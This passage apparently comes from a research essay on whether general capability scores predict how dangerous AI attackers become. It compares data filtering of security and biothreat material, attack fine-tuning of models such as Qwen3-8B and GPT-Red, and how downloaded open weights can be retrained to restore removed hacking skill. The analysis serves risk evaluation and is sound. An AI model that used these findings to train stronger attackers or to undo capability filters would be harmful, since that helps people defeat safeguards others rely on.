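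K3.1 Pro did far better than one would expect from this history. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equally capable on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, which is within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July as the usual lag for open models. If removing the security material set K3.1 Pro back, the delay was too small to distinguish from the normal variation between models.

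Anyone who downloads the weights can also restore some of the skill Moonshot removed by training the model on security tasks. The version that scored 90.5% shows that the same base model can learn from such tasks. Moonshot tested the model as released, not after someone had tried to restore that skill.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text that could help someone build a biological weapon. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for this knowledge. On unrelated benchmarks, they did as well as models trained on the unfiltered text. The researchers also tested what happens when someone tries to restore the missing ability.

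The missing knowledge was hard to put back, even with as many as 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as finished models in which existing methods had suppressed the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues separated a dangerous ability from general capability much more cleanly than Moonshot did, probably for two reasons. They filtered the text before the models had learned anything, while Moonshot started with a model that had already learned a lot about software security. Hacking also shares more with ordinary work. A model can do well on most benchmarks without having learned how to make a particular biological virus more dangerous, but it can't program well without having learned how programs go wrong. Thomson's account of overlapping elements would predict this difference,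 but so would a general factor combined with specific knowledge of biology.

The biology result may not hold for stronger models. The filtered models were small, and the tests mostly measured knowledge. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering left the general ability to apply such information intact, so a capable model with internet access might regain much of what filtering removed.

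### How far attack skill moves by itself

The experiments that report success rates can be put on one scale by comparing the odds of success before and after each change:

| Change | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 writing one untested attack → GPT-Red testing its drafts | about 13% | 84% | about 35 |
| Training Qwen3-8B to attack, familiar goals | 34% | 85% | 11 |
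| Training Qwen3-8B to attack, unfamiliar goals | 21% | 29% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 → K3.1 Pro, without security material | 33% | 81% | about 9 |
| Removing security material from K3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 81% | 0.45 |

For comparison, replacing Gemini 3.6 Flash with the much more capable Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker multiplied the odds of success by between six and nine for most targets in Google DeepMind's test. Practice on a known set of goals can therefore improve an attacker about as much as several steps of general progress. The small model improved much less on goals it had not practiced, though GPT-Red's results suggest that a stronger model with more varied practice can apply more of what it learns to new goals.

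Lowering the skill by removing data seems harder than raising it, at least for hacking. With the identified security material removed from its training data, K3.1 Pro's general score still rose by 11 points, and its odds of hacking successfully rose almost ninefold. Including that material would have roughly doubled the odds again. On these figures, general training accounted for most of the improvement, and security training would have added a smaller but useful amount. The evidence comes from one company's test of one model, and the split would change if the filter had missed much of the security material.

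All of these attackers began as general models. OpenAI started GPT-Red from its best model, and even specialised security models start this way. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba built a cybersecurity model by further training a language model, and tracked its general abilities as well as its security skills. If attack training only works well on a capable model, the general score could still show how dangerous a model might become, even when it doesn't show how dangerous the model is now.

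This objection is probably right about very weak models. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 tries. If it succeeds in only 0.01% of attempts, that chance is below 1%, and it would learn almost nothing. But Qwen3-8B succeeded on about a third of its training goals before training, so even a small model can be capable enough to start. The persuasion experiments also suggest this, since a small model with help matched a much larger one without it.

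It is less clear whether general capability still matters once training is under way. Researchers could test this by giving a weak model and a strong one identical attack training. Suppose the weak model's success rate rose from 10% to 40% and the strong one's from 40% to 80%. The odds of success would have risen sixfold for both, and the general score would still rank them correctly. If both ended at 80%, training would have made up for the difference in capability, and the general score would be a poor predictor of how dangerous trained attackers are. GPT-Red doesn't provide this comparison because OpenAI trained it from a single starting model. Comparing the Qwen and OpenAI projects wouldn't help either, because their methods, goals and amounts of computing power were so different.

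Until someone runs that experiment, a general score is a better guide to models that have had similar amounts of attack training than to a mixture of specialised and ordinary ones. An evaluator who tests only the released version of an open model may also underestimate how well it can attack. On familiar goals, the released Qwen3-8B succeeded one time in three, and a modest amount of training could raise that to more than four times in five. Testing a copy after some attack training would give a more realistic estimate of what a determined user could do with the model.
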